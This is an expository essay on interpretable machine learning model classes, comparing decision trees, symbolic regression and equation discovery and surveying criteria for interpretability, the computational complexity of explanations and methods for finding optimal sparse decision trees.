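# Interpretable model classes: expressiveness against direct mapping to human concepts

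## Models, model classes and the forms in which they are written

An interpretable model class is a family of machine learning models that a person can read. The most widely used methods today train neural networks, which produces a very long list of numbers that a computer can use to make predictions but a person can barely interpret. Other methods produce a short series of yes/no questions, a formula, or an equation for how something changes over time. A doctor or a physicist may be able to follow how a model of this kind gets from the inputs to the answer. Whether they can depends a great deal on the language in which the model is written, and researchers disagree about what that language should look like.

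### Models and model classes

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised learning. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes it, an algorithm takes a large collection of inputs paired with their correct outputs and produces a model that predicts the output for new inputs. The input might be a CT scan and the output the probability that it shows a cancerous tumour. A learned model is therefore a function, meaning that it assigns an output to every input, and these pairs determine which function it is.

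Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, break the procedure into three ingredients: a dataset, a model f(x; θ) with input x and adjustable numbers θ, called parameters, and a cost function that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones, for instance by adding up the squared errors. Fitting the model means finding the θ with the lowest cost. If the model is a straight line, θ consists of its slope and intercept.

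A model class is the set of models eligible for fitting, chosen before the fitting starts. Mehta and colleagues compare three: straight lines, polynomials up to order 3, and polynomials up to order 10, with two, four and eleven parameters respectively. Other authors use the terms function class or hypothesis class, which *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) defines as a set of functions from inputs to outputs, where each function is a model.

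The choice of model class matters to anyone who wants to understand the resulting model. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) argue that opacity often lies more in the space of functions than in the algorithm that searches it. In their view, the algorithm can be as sophisticated as one likes, provided that it searches among models people can understand.

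A model that fits its examples well may still make poor predictions. Training error is the error on the examples used for fitting, but users care about the error on new data. The standard way to estimate that error is to hold back some of the examples, perhaps a tenth, until the fitting is over. Mehta and colleagues show how much the two errors can differ. They generated 100 noisy points from a tenth-order polynomial and fitted all three classes to them. The tenth-order fit had the lowest training error but made the worst predictions on new points, even though the curve behind the data was also of tenth order. With eleven parameters to adjust, the fitted curve had followed the noise, which is called overfitting. Ten thousand points were enough to prevent this within the range of the training data, but predictions still quickly became inaccurate beyond that range.

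Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review double descent, in which error on new data falls as a model gains parameters, rises until the model has just enough to fit every training example exactly, and then falls again. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise, which suggests choosing a model of modest complexity. Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. Lavie and colleagues get the same curve from fitting polynomials, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with simple linear models.

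Smaller models don't always predict better, so accuracy is not a general reason to keep a model small. It is still some reason when a model has fewer parameters than there are examples, which is probably true of nearly every model short enough to read. Lavie and colleagues find that error in this range is highly sensitive to the number of parameters. Where a huge network predicts better, the reason to choose a short model has to be its benefit to the person who reads it.

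### One function, many representations

The expressions x(x + 1) and x² + x define the same function because they give the same number for every x. The first is written as a product and the second as a sum, and each written form is usually called a representation.

Let x be the side of a square garden in metres. Then x² + x describes the area of the square plus a strip one metre wide along one side, while x(x + 1) describes the area of a rectangle one metre longer than it is wide. Both expressions have five symbols, if one counts the power and the multiplication, and they always make the same predictions. But a gardener who thinks in squares and strips will find x² + x easier to read.

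De Franca and Kronberger (2025), in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, note that any expression has infinitely many equivalents. For example, one can rewrite x₁ + x₁ as 2x₁, or add the term (x₂/x₂ − 1) to 2x₁, since that term is zero whenever x₂ is nonzero. *EGG-SR* (2025) gives a less contrived pair, log(x₁³x₂²) and log(x₁³) + log(x₂²). Programs that search for formulas waste a lot of effort revisiting equivalent expressions. De Franca and Kronberger cite earlier work in which up to 60% of the expressions visited by one common search method were equivalent to ones it had already visited, even though the formulas had fewer than 15 symbols.

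Decision trees, which reach an answer through a branching series of questions, can also express the same rule in different forms, and the form matters when data are missing. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the rule "predict yes if X₁ and X₂ are both true". One tree for this rule tests X₁ first and another tests X₂ first. They agree on every complete case. But if X₁ is missing and X₂ is false, the tree that starts with X₁ cannot get past its first question, while the other predicts "no".

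The two trees also rank the two variables in opposite order of importance. Gini importance, a standard measure, scores each variable by how cleanly its questions sort the cases. If X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, the variable in the second question scores twice as high as the variable in the first. The ranking therefore reflects the order of the questions in each tree, not the function.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) formally defines two trees T and T′ as predictively equivalent when κ_T(x) = κ_T′(x) for every possible input x, where κ_T is the function that T computes. The definition also works for other kinds of model, so a single tree could be equivalent to a random forest, which is a large collection of trees that vote.

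In practice, different trees often express the same function. On each of four datasets, McTavish and colleagues collected every tree at most three questions deep that scored nearly as well as the best one. For data on re-arrest among people released from prison, they found an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 distinct functions. For data on whether people would accept a shopping coupon, they found 666 trees and 55 functions. Part of this redundancy is trivial, because many of the duplicates end in a question whose two answers lead to the same prediction. Without those duplicates, there were still 3,913 trees for the re-arrest data, nearly two for every function.

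Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that the method behind these counts can be exponentially slow and might fail to recognise that two trees are equivalent if the software does not run in exactly the same way each time. Such failures could only make the number of distinct functions look too large, so the redundancy is at least as bad as reported.

Accuracy is a property of the function a model computes, so rewriting the model in an equivalent form changes neither its predictions nor its accuracy, but readability depends on the form. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore always about a particular way of writing it down, for a particular reader with certain training and limited time.

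### Black boxes and explanations added afterwards

A black box is a model whose workings nobody can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this happens either because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as with most deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is a black box because it is proprietary. Judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it.

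A post hoc explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates it in simpler terms. The alternative is to use an inherently interpretable model from the start, meaning one whose own representation a reader can follow without help from a further model. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so one that cannot replace the black box must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the person who receives it has no obvious way of knowing which group her case is in.

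Even an imitation that closely matches a model's outputs for the people in a dataset does not show how the model reached those outputs or what it would do with other people. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and do not use race. In the data that Rudin has worked with, race is correlated with both. A rule based on race could therefore imitate such a model fairly accurately, and a defendant would then be told that the model predicts his arrest because he is black, even though it does not use race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

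An explanation can match its model exactly, so the slogan "explanations must be wrong" is a little too strong. McTavish and colleagues convert a tree into a minimal logical formula that agrees with it on every complete input, and the formula is useful even to someone who already has the tree. Rudin allows for this case, since she counts a model with a perfectly faithful explanation as already interpretable and directs her criticism at explanations that only approximate the model.

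*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes a case for approximations and other post hoc explanations. A diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past patients may help her even if it reveals nothing about how it works. People, the article adds, may explain their own decisions through a process separate from the one that made them. And a post hoc explanation does not reduce predictive performance, because the original model stays in place. These points seem right, but they show that such explanations can be useful, not that they are faithful, and a defendant who wants to contest a prediction needs a faithful explanation.

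Rudin's position also requires readable models that are good enough to use. Her main example is a list of three if-then rules, found by an algorithm called CORELS, which uses age, sex and the number of past offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She holds that results like this are typical when each input is a meaningful quantity such as age. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues go further and find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They accept that neural networks currently do better on raw data such as images and sound, although some of those networks can be interpretable too. They also accept that shrinking a model almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when the result is extremely small.

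### Three kinds of readable output

Three methods that produce readable models write them in quite different languages. Here is one line from each, with invented numbers in the formula and the equation:

- from a decision tree: "More than three prior offences? If yes, predict arrest; if no, go on to the next question."
- from symbolic regression, which searches over mathematical expressions for one that fits the data: y = 0.8x₁² / (x₂ + 3.1)
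- from equation discovery, which assembles equations out of terms supplied in advance: dN/dt = 0.5N − 0.02NP

The last line is the textbook equation for a population of prey, N, that shares its territory with P predators. It gives the rate at which N changes, where 0.5N is the growth of the prey and 0.02NP is the loss to predators. Ecologists already had names for both terms. The formula from symbolic regression may fit its data just as well, but its x₂ + 3.1 need not stand for anything. Usage varies, though, and De Franca and Kronberger, for example, treat "equation discovery" as another name for symbolic regression. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the two because it shows who chose the building blocks.

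These languages can be compared by their expressiveness, compactness and direct mapping to human concepts. Expressiveness is the range of functions that a model class can represent or approximate. Polynomials of order 10 are more expressive than straight lines, since every straight line is also a polynomial of order 10 with most of its coefficients at zero. Compactness is how small a representation is, counted in leaves for a tree, in terms or symbols for a formula, or in bits for any representation. Direct mapping means that each part of a representation corresponds to a word or concept the reader already has. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a similar property, where every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. Guidotti and colleagues ask that each input have a meaning so well established that the user needs no further explanation.

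A representation can easily have some of these properties without the rest. Mehta and colleagues generated some of their data from the curve 2x − 10x⁵ + 15x¹⁰, which has only three terms and comes from a fairly expressive class, but hardly any reader has a word for 15x¹⁰. There is a word for every term in the prey equation because an ecologist knew in advance what sort of thing to look for. Can one representation have all three properties for a problem where nobody knows the answer beforehand?

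## What makes a model class interpretable

Researchers have proposed several criteria for an interpretable model, and an ordinary model can meet some of them and fail others. Three examples illustrate this. The first is a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, which are the end points that hold its predictions. The second is a linear model with 500 weights, which multiplies each of 500 inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The third is a short formula, such as y = 0.8x₁² / (x₂ + 3.1), for a reader who does not know what x₁ and x₂ measure.

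### Michie's criteria and the performance of the reader

In 1988 Donald Michie, an early British researcher in artificial intelligence, set out three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion adds that those symbols must be useful to a person in practice. Under this criterion, as Schmid explains in *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning*, a person who receives the learned model must perform better than one who has only studied the training data.

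The strong criterion excludes very little. All three awkward cases consist of explicit symbols, and even a neural network could be printed as a very long formula. The criterion also doesn't require the symbols to mean anything to the reader. Schmid reproduces two programs that define a grandparent, both of which a learning system can derive from a family tree. The first uses only "father" and "mother" and needs four rules, one for each combination. The second needs three, because it introduces a new relation, p1, and defines a grandparent as a p1 of a p1. The reader has to work out that p1 means "parent".

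The ultra-strong criterion requires more, but its result depends on what the person may use and how long she has. With the 1,000-leaf tree on paper, she can look up a prediction quite quickly. If the tree is balanced, she needs at most ten yes/no questions, which can distinguish 1,024 outcomes. She could not do this from memory. With a calculator, she can also apply the unnamed formula, and she may predict very well without knowing what the inputs mean. The criterion therefore measures whether a model makes people more effective, which is not quite the same as whether they understand it. Applying it also requires an experiment with readers, because inspecting the model is not enough.

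### Three kinds of transparency

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three kinds of transparency: simulatability and decomposability, which are properties of the model, and algorithmic transparency, which is a property of the algorithm that produced it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work behind one prediction. The choice matters for the 1,000-leaf tree, which contains 999 questions, far more than anyone can keep in mind, but may need only ten of them for a single prediction. The linear model is hard to simulate in either sense because every prediction takes 500 multiplications and about as many additions, while the short formula is easy to simulate in both.

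What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, but Lipton thinks human cognition is limited enough that estimates would differ by only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability, which is close to direct mapping, requires every part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. The earlier verdicts are reversed under this test. The big tree and the linear model can pass, because each question in the tree may have a plain description, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and each weight in the linear model may stand for the strength of an association. The formula fails because its inputs are anonymous, which Lipton expressly rules out.

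Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data, while deep learning offers no such guarantee. The guarantee for linear models is useful to an engineer who retrains a model automatically every night, but it doesn't help someone trying to interpret a model with 500 weights.

Even a weight with a clear label can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The likely reason is that vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. If the model leaves out what makes them vulnerable, the weight on vaccination will partly reflect their higher risk, and vaccination will seem to raise the risk of flu.

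### Rudin's constraints

Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, because she considers interpretability a domain-specific notion. In her 2018 paper against explaining black boxes, she writes that an interpretable model is usually one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or reflects knowledge of the domain. Her 2021 survey with colleagues similarly defines an interpretable model as one that obeys a domain-specific set of constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. One such constraint is sparsity, which limits a model to a few inputs or a few rules. Another is monotonicity. For example, a bank may insist that a higher income never raises the estimated risk of default, other things being equal.

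On this view, the 500-weight model might be acceptable in one field and useless in another. The bank can check its monotonicity constraint by looking at the sign of one weight. In the 1,000-leaf tree, income may appear in hundreds of questions, so the bank would need a computer to check the constraint. The unnamed formula is the hardest to check, because nobody can say whether y should rise with x₁ without knowing what x₁ is.

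The definition fits how people use models, but a neural network can obey a monotonicity constraint and still be unreadable, so whether a model counts as interpretable depends mostly on whether people find it easier to understand. Rudin would presumably say that the users in each domain must decide what helps them. That seems fair, but it means the definition provides no general way to rank trees against formulas.

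### Two ways to grasp a function

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, starts from models that most people already regard as interpretable and looks for what they have in common. He considers only how well people understand the function that a model computes, and treats whether that function is true of the world as a separate question. He therefore sees the flu example as a problem of understanding the world with a model rather than understanding the model. The distinction is sound, but a doctor who reads the weight on vaccination probably wants to learn about flu itself.

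A reader can understand a linear model one input at a time. If w₃ is the weight on x₃, then raising x₃ by one changes the output by w₃, whatever the starting values of x₃ and the other inputs. Anyone who knows how the model responds to changes in its inputs at one point therefore knows how it responds everywhere. This remains true with 500 weights, even if the reader can't keep them all in mind.

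A decision tree instead divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and makes the same prediction throughout each box. A reader can't infer the prediction in one box from the prediction in another, so she has to start with the whole division and work down to the individual values. The number of available inputs matters less here, because a small tree can ignore most of them, but the size of the tree matters a great deal. Räz points out that a tree without a size limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so he counts only small trees as interpretable. He gives no cut-off because he considers interpretability a matter of degree.

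The only functions that belong to both classes are constants, which give the same output for every input. Mathematical properties such as smoothness or continuity can't explain why both classes are readable, because small trees generally lack them. Räz concludes that interpretability has two paradigms, one based on the form of the function and the other on the form of the division into boxes.

He then examines two more expressive classes to see how much of this they keep. A generalised additive model has the form

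f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ),

where each fᵢ may be a curve instead of a straight line. The effect of one more year of age now depends on how old the person is, so knowledge of one point no longer extends to the rest. But it still does not depend on her blood pressure or any other input. A reader can plot each curve separately and read the model as a set of n pictures.

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use hinge functions such as (x − t)₊, which is zero until x reaches t and then rises in a straight line. The model adds up hinges and products of hinges. The bends divide the input space, somewhat as a tree does, and the products let one input alter the effect of another. To interpret the model, a reader first groups the terms by the variables they contain. Terms in one variable can be plotted together as a line and terms in two as a surface, but there is no simple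 picture for three or more. The model selection procedure penalises both extra variables and extra bends, and Räz notes that there is no theory of how to weigh one against the other.

He concludes from these cases that interpretability tends to fall as four things increase: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the complexity of the curves in single variables, and the degree of interaction between variables. These four dimensions do not combine into a single score. A small tree, for instance, can involve interactions among many variables and still be easy to read, because the interactions are expressed as simple yes/no questions.

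The 1,000-leaf tree scores poorly because of its size, and the 500-weight model because of its number of inputs. The unnamed formula scores much better than both because it has only two inputs, one square and one division. Its reader does not know what it is about, but none of the four dimensions measures this.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Researchers can also compare model classes without consulting human readers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one class more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer certain questions about its models, such as which inputs suffice for a given output.

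Suppose a bank's model uses three yes/no inputs, which record whether the applicant has a steady income, owns a home and has a guarantor. It approves the loan if the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two. For an applicant who has all three, income and home together ensure approval whether or not she has a guarantor, and neither would do so alone. The pair "income: yes, home: yes" is therefore a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. "Income: yes, guarantor: yes" is another. Barceló and colleagues do not require the set to be minimal, so under their definition the full list of an applicant's values is always a sufficient reason.

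A sufficient reason can be minimal without being the smallest one. Two reasons are each sufficient for refusing an applicant with none of the three assets. The first is that she has no steady income, and the second is that she has neither a home nor a guarantor. Both are minimal because every condition in them is needed, but the first has fewer conditions.

Barceló and colleagues also study the smallest change that would reverse an output, which for this applicant means acquiring an income and one other asset. They also ask how many of the possible cases lead to a "yes" once some inputs are fixed. If the bank knows only that someone has a steady income, three of the four remaining combinations lead to approval. *Unifying Formal Explanations* describes a recent shift towards probabilistic reasons like this, which make an output likely without guaranteeing it.

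A problem is easy here if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody has found such a method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems that are complete for the classes Σ₂ᵖ or #P are probably harder still. The table shows Barceló and colleagues' results for models with yes/no inputs and outputs. The linear models output "yes" if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold.

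| Question about one prediction | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs suffice for the output? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that suffices? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many cases give "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

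A computer can check whether some inputs suffice in a tree by removing every branch that contradicts their values and seeing whether the remaining leaves agree. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder, because it need not lie on the path that the case takes through the tree. Suppose the bank's tree first checks whether the applicant has a home. If not, it checks for a guarantor, and if there is none, it ends in refusal. The applicant with no assets gets the explanation "no home, no guarantor", but the smallest sufficient reason is her lack of income, which is not on her path.

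In a linear model, a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly each one supports the current output, then fix them in that order until no values of the others could reverse it. Counting cases is harder, since it means counting all the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. This difficulty is less serious than it looks in the table, because Barceló and colleagues show that it disappears if the weights are whole numbers of modest size, and that a computer can efficiently approximate the count whatever the weights. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for neural networks.

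These results match the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Neither of those first two classes is more interpretable than the other overall. Barceló and colleagues also find some support for the belief that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, for a restricted type of network and under a plausible but unproven assumption.

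### Later results on whole models, votes and sums

Whether trees or linear models are easier to explain can depend on the question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies the smallest set of inputs that suffices for every case at once, which consists of the inputs that ever make a difference. Finding this set is easy for trees and coNP-complete for linear models. For a single prediction, the linear model is the easy one, as the table shows.

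Trees benefit because a model as a whole has only one minimal sufficient reason, as Bassan and colleagues prove. A single prediction can have many minimal sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a model outputs "yes" when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true. If all 20 are true, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so this prediction has 184,756 such reasons. The only minimal sufficient reason for the model as a whole contains all 20 inputs.

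Linear models do badly because an input can have a weight and still never matter. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when 4x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ is at least 4, and every input is 0 or 1. The first two terms add up to 0, 4 or 8, so adding 1 from x₃ never moves the total across the threshold. With 500 uneven weights, finding the inputs that never matter can take a huge amount of work. So the easy reading that Räz describes, where each weight shows what its input does, holds for a linear model that outputs a number, but not fully for one that applies a threshold.

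Many practical systems combine several models by a vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, find that this makes explanations much harder to compute, even if every model is tiny. With just two linear models, it is already hard to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. For decision trees, by contrast, four of the study's five questions become easy if the number of trees is fixed. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is already hard for one tree.

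The study therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability is a priority. This advice probably wouldn't help a human reader much. It is based on methods whose number of steps grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. With k fixed at three, the problem counts as computationally easy, even though three trees with 1,000 leaves each give about a billion combinations.

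*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that an additive model's smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find if each fᵢ is a spline, a smooth curve made of simple polynomial pieces. They are hard to find if each fᵢ is a neural network or a large collection of trees and the inputs are continuous. The method requires the highest and lowest values that each fᵢ can reach. These are quick to calculate for a spline, but a neural network can have a hard-to-find peak almost anywhere, even with a single input.

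The difference disappears if the inputs take only a few values, because a computer can then try every value. Replacing exact ages with age bands may therefore turn a hard problem into an easy one. The computational criterion is also sensitive to whether a curve came from a spline or a network, which may not matter to someone who reads the model from plots and might hardly notice the difference.

### What the computational criterion leaves out

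The criterion also doesn't account for things that matter a great deal to her, including the length of the answer. Take a linear model with 500 equal weights that outputs "yes" when at least 250 inputs are true. If all 500 inputs are true, a computer finds a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason is a list of 250 inputs, which hardly anyone would call an explanation.

The criterion measures effort relative to the size of the model, so writing the same function as a larger model can make it count as more interpretable. Any function of 30 yes/no inputs has a decision tree, in the worst case with 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion. If someone wrote out a small neural network as a tree of this size, the criterion would count checking a sufficient reason as easy, even though the tree would compute the same function and be harder for a reader to use.

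Most importantly, the criterion ignores what the symbols mean. If we rename income, home and guarantor in the bank's model to x₁₇, x₂₀₃ and x₈₈, every complexity result stays the same. The computer still finds a sufficient reason at once, but the applicant now learns that the bank approved her loan because x₁₇ and x₂₀₃ were true. The unnamed formula poses no difficulty for the same reason. Its two inputs form only four sets, so the search is easy as long as each set is easy to check.

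Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people, that their analysis covers the worst case, and that its results depend on which questions are chosen. Their results are valuable as limits on what a reader can learn about a model from software. A short answer that software can find quickly is some help, but only if the reader knows what its terms refer to.

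### A class, a model or a reader

Some of these criteria apply to a class, some to a single model and some to a model together with a reader. The computational criterion applies only to a class, because it concerns how effort grows as the models in the class get bigger. Simulatability applies to single models. The ultra-strong criterion applies to a model together with a reader, because its definition refers to a person.

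It makes sense to judge interpretability by model class, because someone who has learned to read one additive model can read the next in the same way, and she knows before training that it will have no hidden interactions. Guidotti and colleagues have this sort of guarantee in mind when they locate opacity in the space of functions that an algorithm searches. But the functions in a class don't alone determine how interpretable it is. Over yes/no inputs, a large enough tree and a large enough neural network can each express any function, but they differ in how they represent it and in how much space the representation takes.

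A decision tree with five leaves and one with 1,000 belong to the same model class, but a person can hold only the smaller one in mind. A reader who knows a model's class knows how to read it, but whether she can read all of it depends on its size.

Interpretability also depends on the reader, as the formula with unnamed variables shows. Suppose a driving instructor learns that y is the stopping distance of a car, x₁ its speed and x₂ a measure of the road's grip. She will see at once that the distance grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as the grip improves. She may still wonder about the 3.1, but she can now say what most of the formula means and notice if it gives an absurd answer, even though the formula itself has not changed. The new labels would be much less helpful to someone who has never heard of squaring a number.

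It makes sense to call a model class interpretable if its definition covers what the reader needs to understand its models. "Decision trees" is too broad a definition for that, but "decision trees with at most ten leaves, over measurements that a nurse takes every day" is much more promising, because it limits the size of every model and ensures that the intended reader has a word for each input.

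## Decision trees: questions asked in the reader's own variables

People who want an interpretable model often start with a decision tree because its questions are about things they have already named and measured, such as age or blood pressure. These names make the tree much easier to understand, but they come with the data, and the learning algorithm only chooses which questions to use and in what order.

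### How a tree grows

Suppose a hospital has records of ten patients, five of whom returned within a month, and wants to predict who will return. The algorithm starts with all ten in one group and tries every available yes/no question, such as "over 65?" or "lives alone?". It keeps the question that best separates the patients who returned from those who didn't.

To compare questions, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is Gini impurity. If a fraction p of the group returned, the impurity is

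1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group, with the first put back before the second is drawn, have different outcomes. It is 0 if everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them returned, so the ten patients start at 0.5.

Suppose four of the five patients over 65 returned, but only one of the five younger ones. Each group then has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The average, weighted by group size, is also 0.32, so this question reduces the impurity by 0.18. Eight patients live alone, and five of them returned, while neither of the other two did. Asking "lives alone?" therefore gives groups with impurities of 0.47 and 0. Their weighted average is 0.375, a reduction of only 0.125, so the algorithm puts "over 65?" at the top of the tree.

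It then repeats the process on each of the two groups, looking for the best question there. When a group is pure or too small to divide further, it becomes a leaf, which predicts the most common outcome in the group. Many programs also prune the finished tree by removing branches that contribute little.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach greedy because it takes the best question at each point without looking ahead. CART, a program from 1984, works this way. Greedy methods are fast, but they can miss questions that are only useful together. Suppose a drug helps men under 50 and women over 50 but nobody else, and the four groups are equally large. Dividing the patients by sex or age alone leaves two groups in which the drug helped exactly half, so the impurity stays at 0.5. The two questions together would identify everyone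 the drug helps, but because neither lowers the impurity by itself, a greedy algorithm may first choose an irrelevant question that does slightly better by chance.

### Optimal sparse trees

The alternative is to score whole trees and look for the best one. For a tree T, Babbar and colleagues minimise

(fraction of cases that T gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves in T),

subject to a limit on depth, which is the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and a leaf. The penalty λ sets the price of a leaf. A single leaf for the ten patients would be wrong half the time and score 0.5 + λ. The tree that asks only "over 65?" gets two patients wrong and scores 0.2 + 2λ, so the question is worth asking if λ is below 0.3. With 1,000 patients and λ = 0.01, every extra leaf has to correct more than ten mistakes.

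Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many candidates. A full tree of depth 3 has seven questions. With 20 yes/no variables to choose from, there are 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, ways to choose those questions. At depth 4 there are fifteen questions and about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose them. Probably no efficient algorithm can always find the best tree, because Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete (cited in *Proper decision trees*, 2025).

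The fastest exact programs use branch and bound, which skips any part of the search that cannot contain the best tree. Suppose λ is 0.02 and making a certain group a leaf would produce errors on 1% of all patients. That leaf would add 0.03 to the objective. Any further question would create at least two leaves, which add 0.04 even if they make no mistakes, so the program can make the group a leaf without trying any questions on it. These programs also store their results. The women over 65 are the same group whether the question about sex or the one about age comes first, so the program only has to solve that group once.

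Even so, Babbar and colleagues report that exact methods work only on medium-sized datasets with tens of features, and only for shallow trees. Tens of features is a tight limit because the program usually treats every cut-off as a separate yes/no feature. If the patients have 60 different ages, there are 59 places to cut, and ten measurements of this kind produce almost 600 features. People often give the program a shortlist of cut-offs, as Babbar and colleagues do in their own experiments, and the resulting tree is then optimal only among trees that use the shortlist.

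Exact search usually improves accuracy only modestly: Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, though the gap reached 10 points on some datasets. Their method, SPLIT, searches exhaustively only near the top of the tree, where they found that greedy choices reduce performance most, and chooses the remaining questions greedily. It can then replace the greedy parts with optimal ones. They report that SPLIT is over 100 times faster than the best exact methods, with a negligible loss of performance.

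Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, ran two programs on 67 datasets with up to 58 features and 58,000 cases. Neither program guarantees an optimal tree. On a laptop, IAI, limited to depth 6, took 70 seconds on average and 39 minutes at worst. ITI, a simpler program, took about a tenth of a second on average. Researchers were still trying to speed up the exact search for an optimal tree in September 2026. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reduces the number of features and cases in the search, and *Literati* (2026) works towards an "anytime" method, which gives a usable tree even if the user interrupts it.

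### Where the words come from

Izza and colleagues reproduce a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It checks the length first and predicts "skip" if the message is long. If the message is short and starts a new thread, it predicts "read". For a short follow-up, it predicts "read" if the author is known and "skip" if not.

Every path from the top of this tree to a leaf translates directly into a sentence, such as "if the message is short and it is a follow-up and the author is known, then the person will read it". The reader needs to understand only "if", "and", and three properties of messages that she could check herself. Nothing else in the tree needs a name because a tree, unlike a formula, doesn't combine its inputs into new quantities.

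The cut-offs are a partial exception. "Over 65" is close to a category that people already use, but the algorithm could just as easily have chosen "over 61.5", which is not. The reader can still apply the question, since she knows what age is, but she may wonder what is special about 61.5. Often the number has no special meaning and just happened to fall between the ages of two patients in the data.

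How easy a tree is to understand depends heavily on its inputs. A tree that takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit might test whether the pixel in row 14, column 9 is brighter than 120, and then run a similar test on the pixel in row 20, column 17. Anyone can carry out these tests, and each path is still a correct "if ... and ... then" sentence, but readers have no concept that corresponds to the brightness of one pixel in a digit. If the writer had placed the same digit slightly further to the right, the same test would have applied to a different part of the stroke. The tree would be much easier to follow if its inputs were "has a closed loop" or "has a horizontal bar at the top", but a person or another program would first have to find the loops and bars.

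So whether a tree maps directly to human concepts depends on both the tree and its inputs. Trees have the advantage of preserving the meaning of their input variables, but they can't make an uninterpretable variable meaningful.

### Conditions that a path does not need

Even with well-named inputs, a path can be a poor explanation. In the message tree, the path for the short follow-up from a known author gives three conditions for "read", but the second, that the message is a follow-up, makes no difference. The prediction would also have been "read" if the message had started a new thread, so "short, from a known author" is a sufficient reason. The tree includes the question about the thread because it matters for short messages from unknown authors.

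Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if at least one of its conditions can be removed while the rest still guarantee the prediction. To find the unnecessary conditions, they drop each condition in turn and restore it if the remaining ones no longer guarantee the prediction. This took 0.06 seconds on average for a whole IAI tree, and a patient reader could do it by hand for a small tree.

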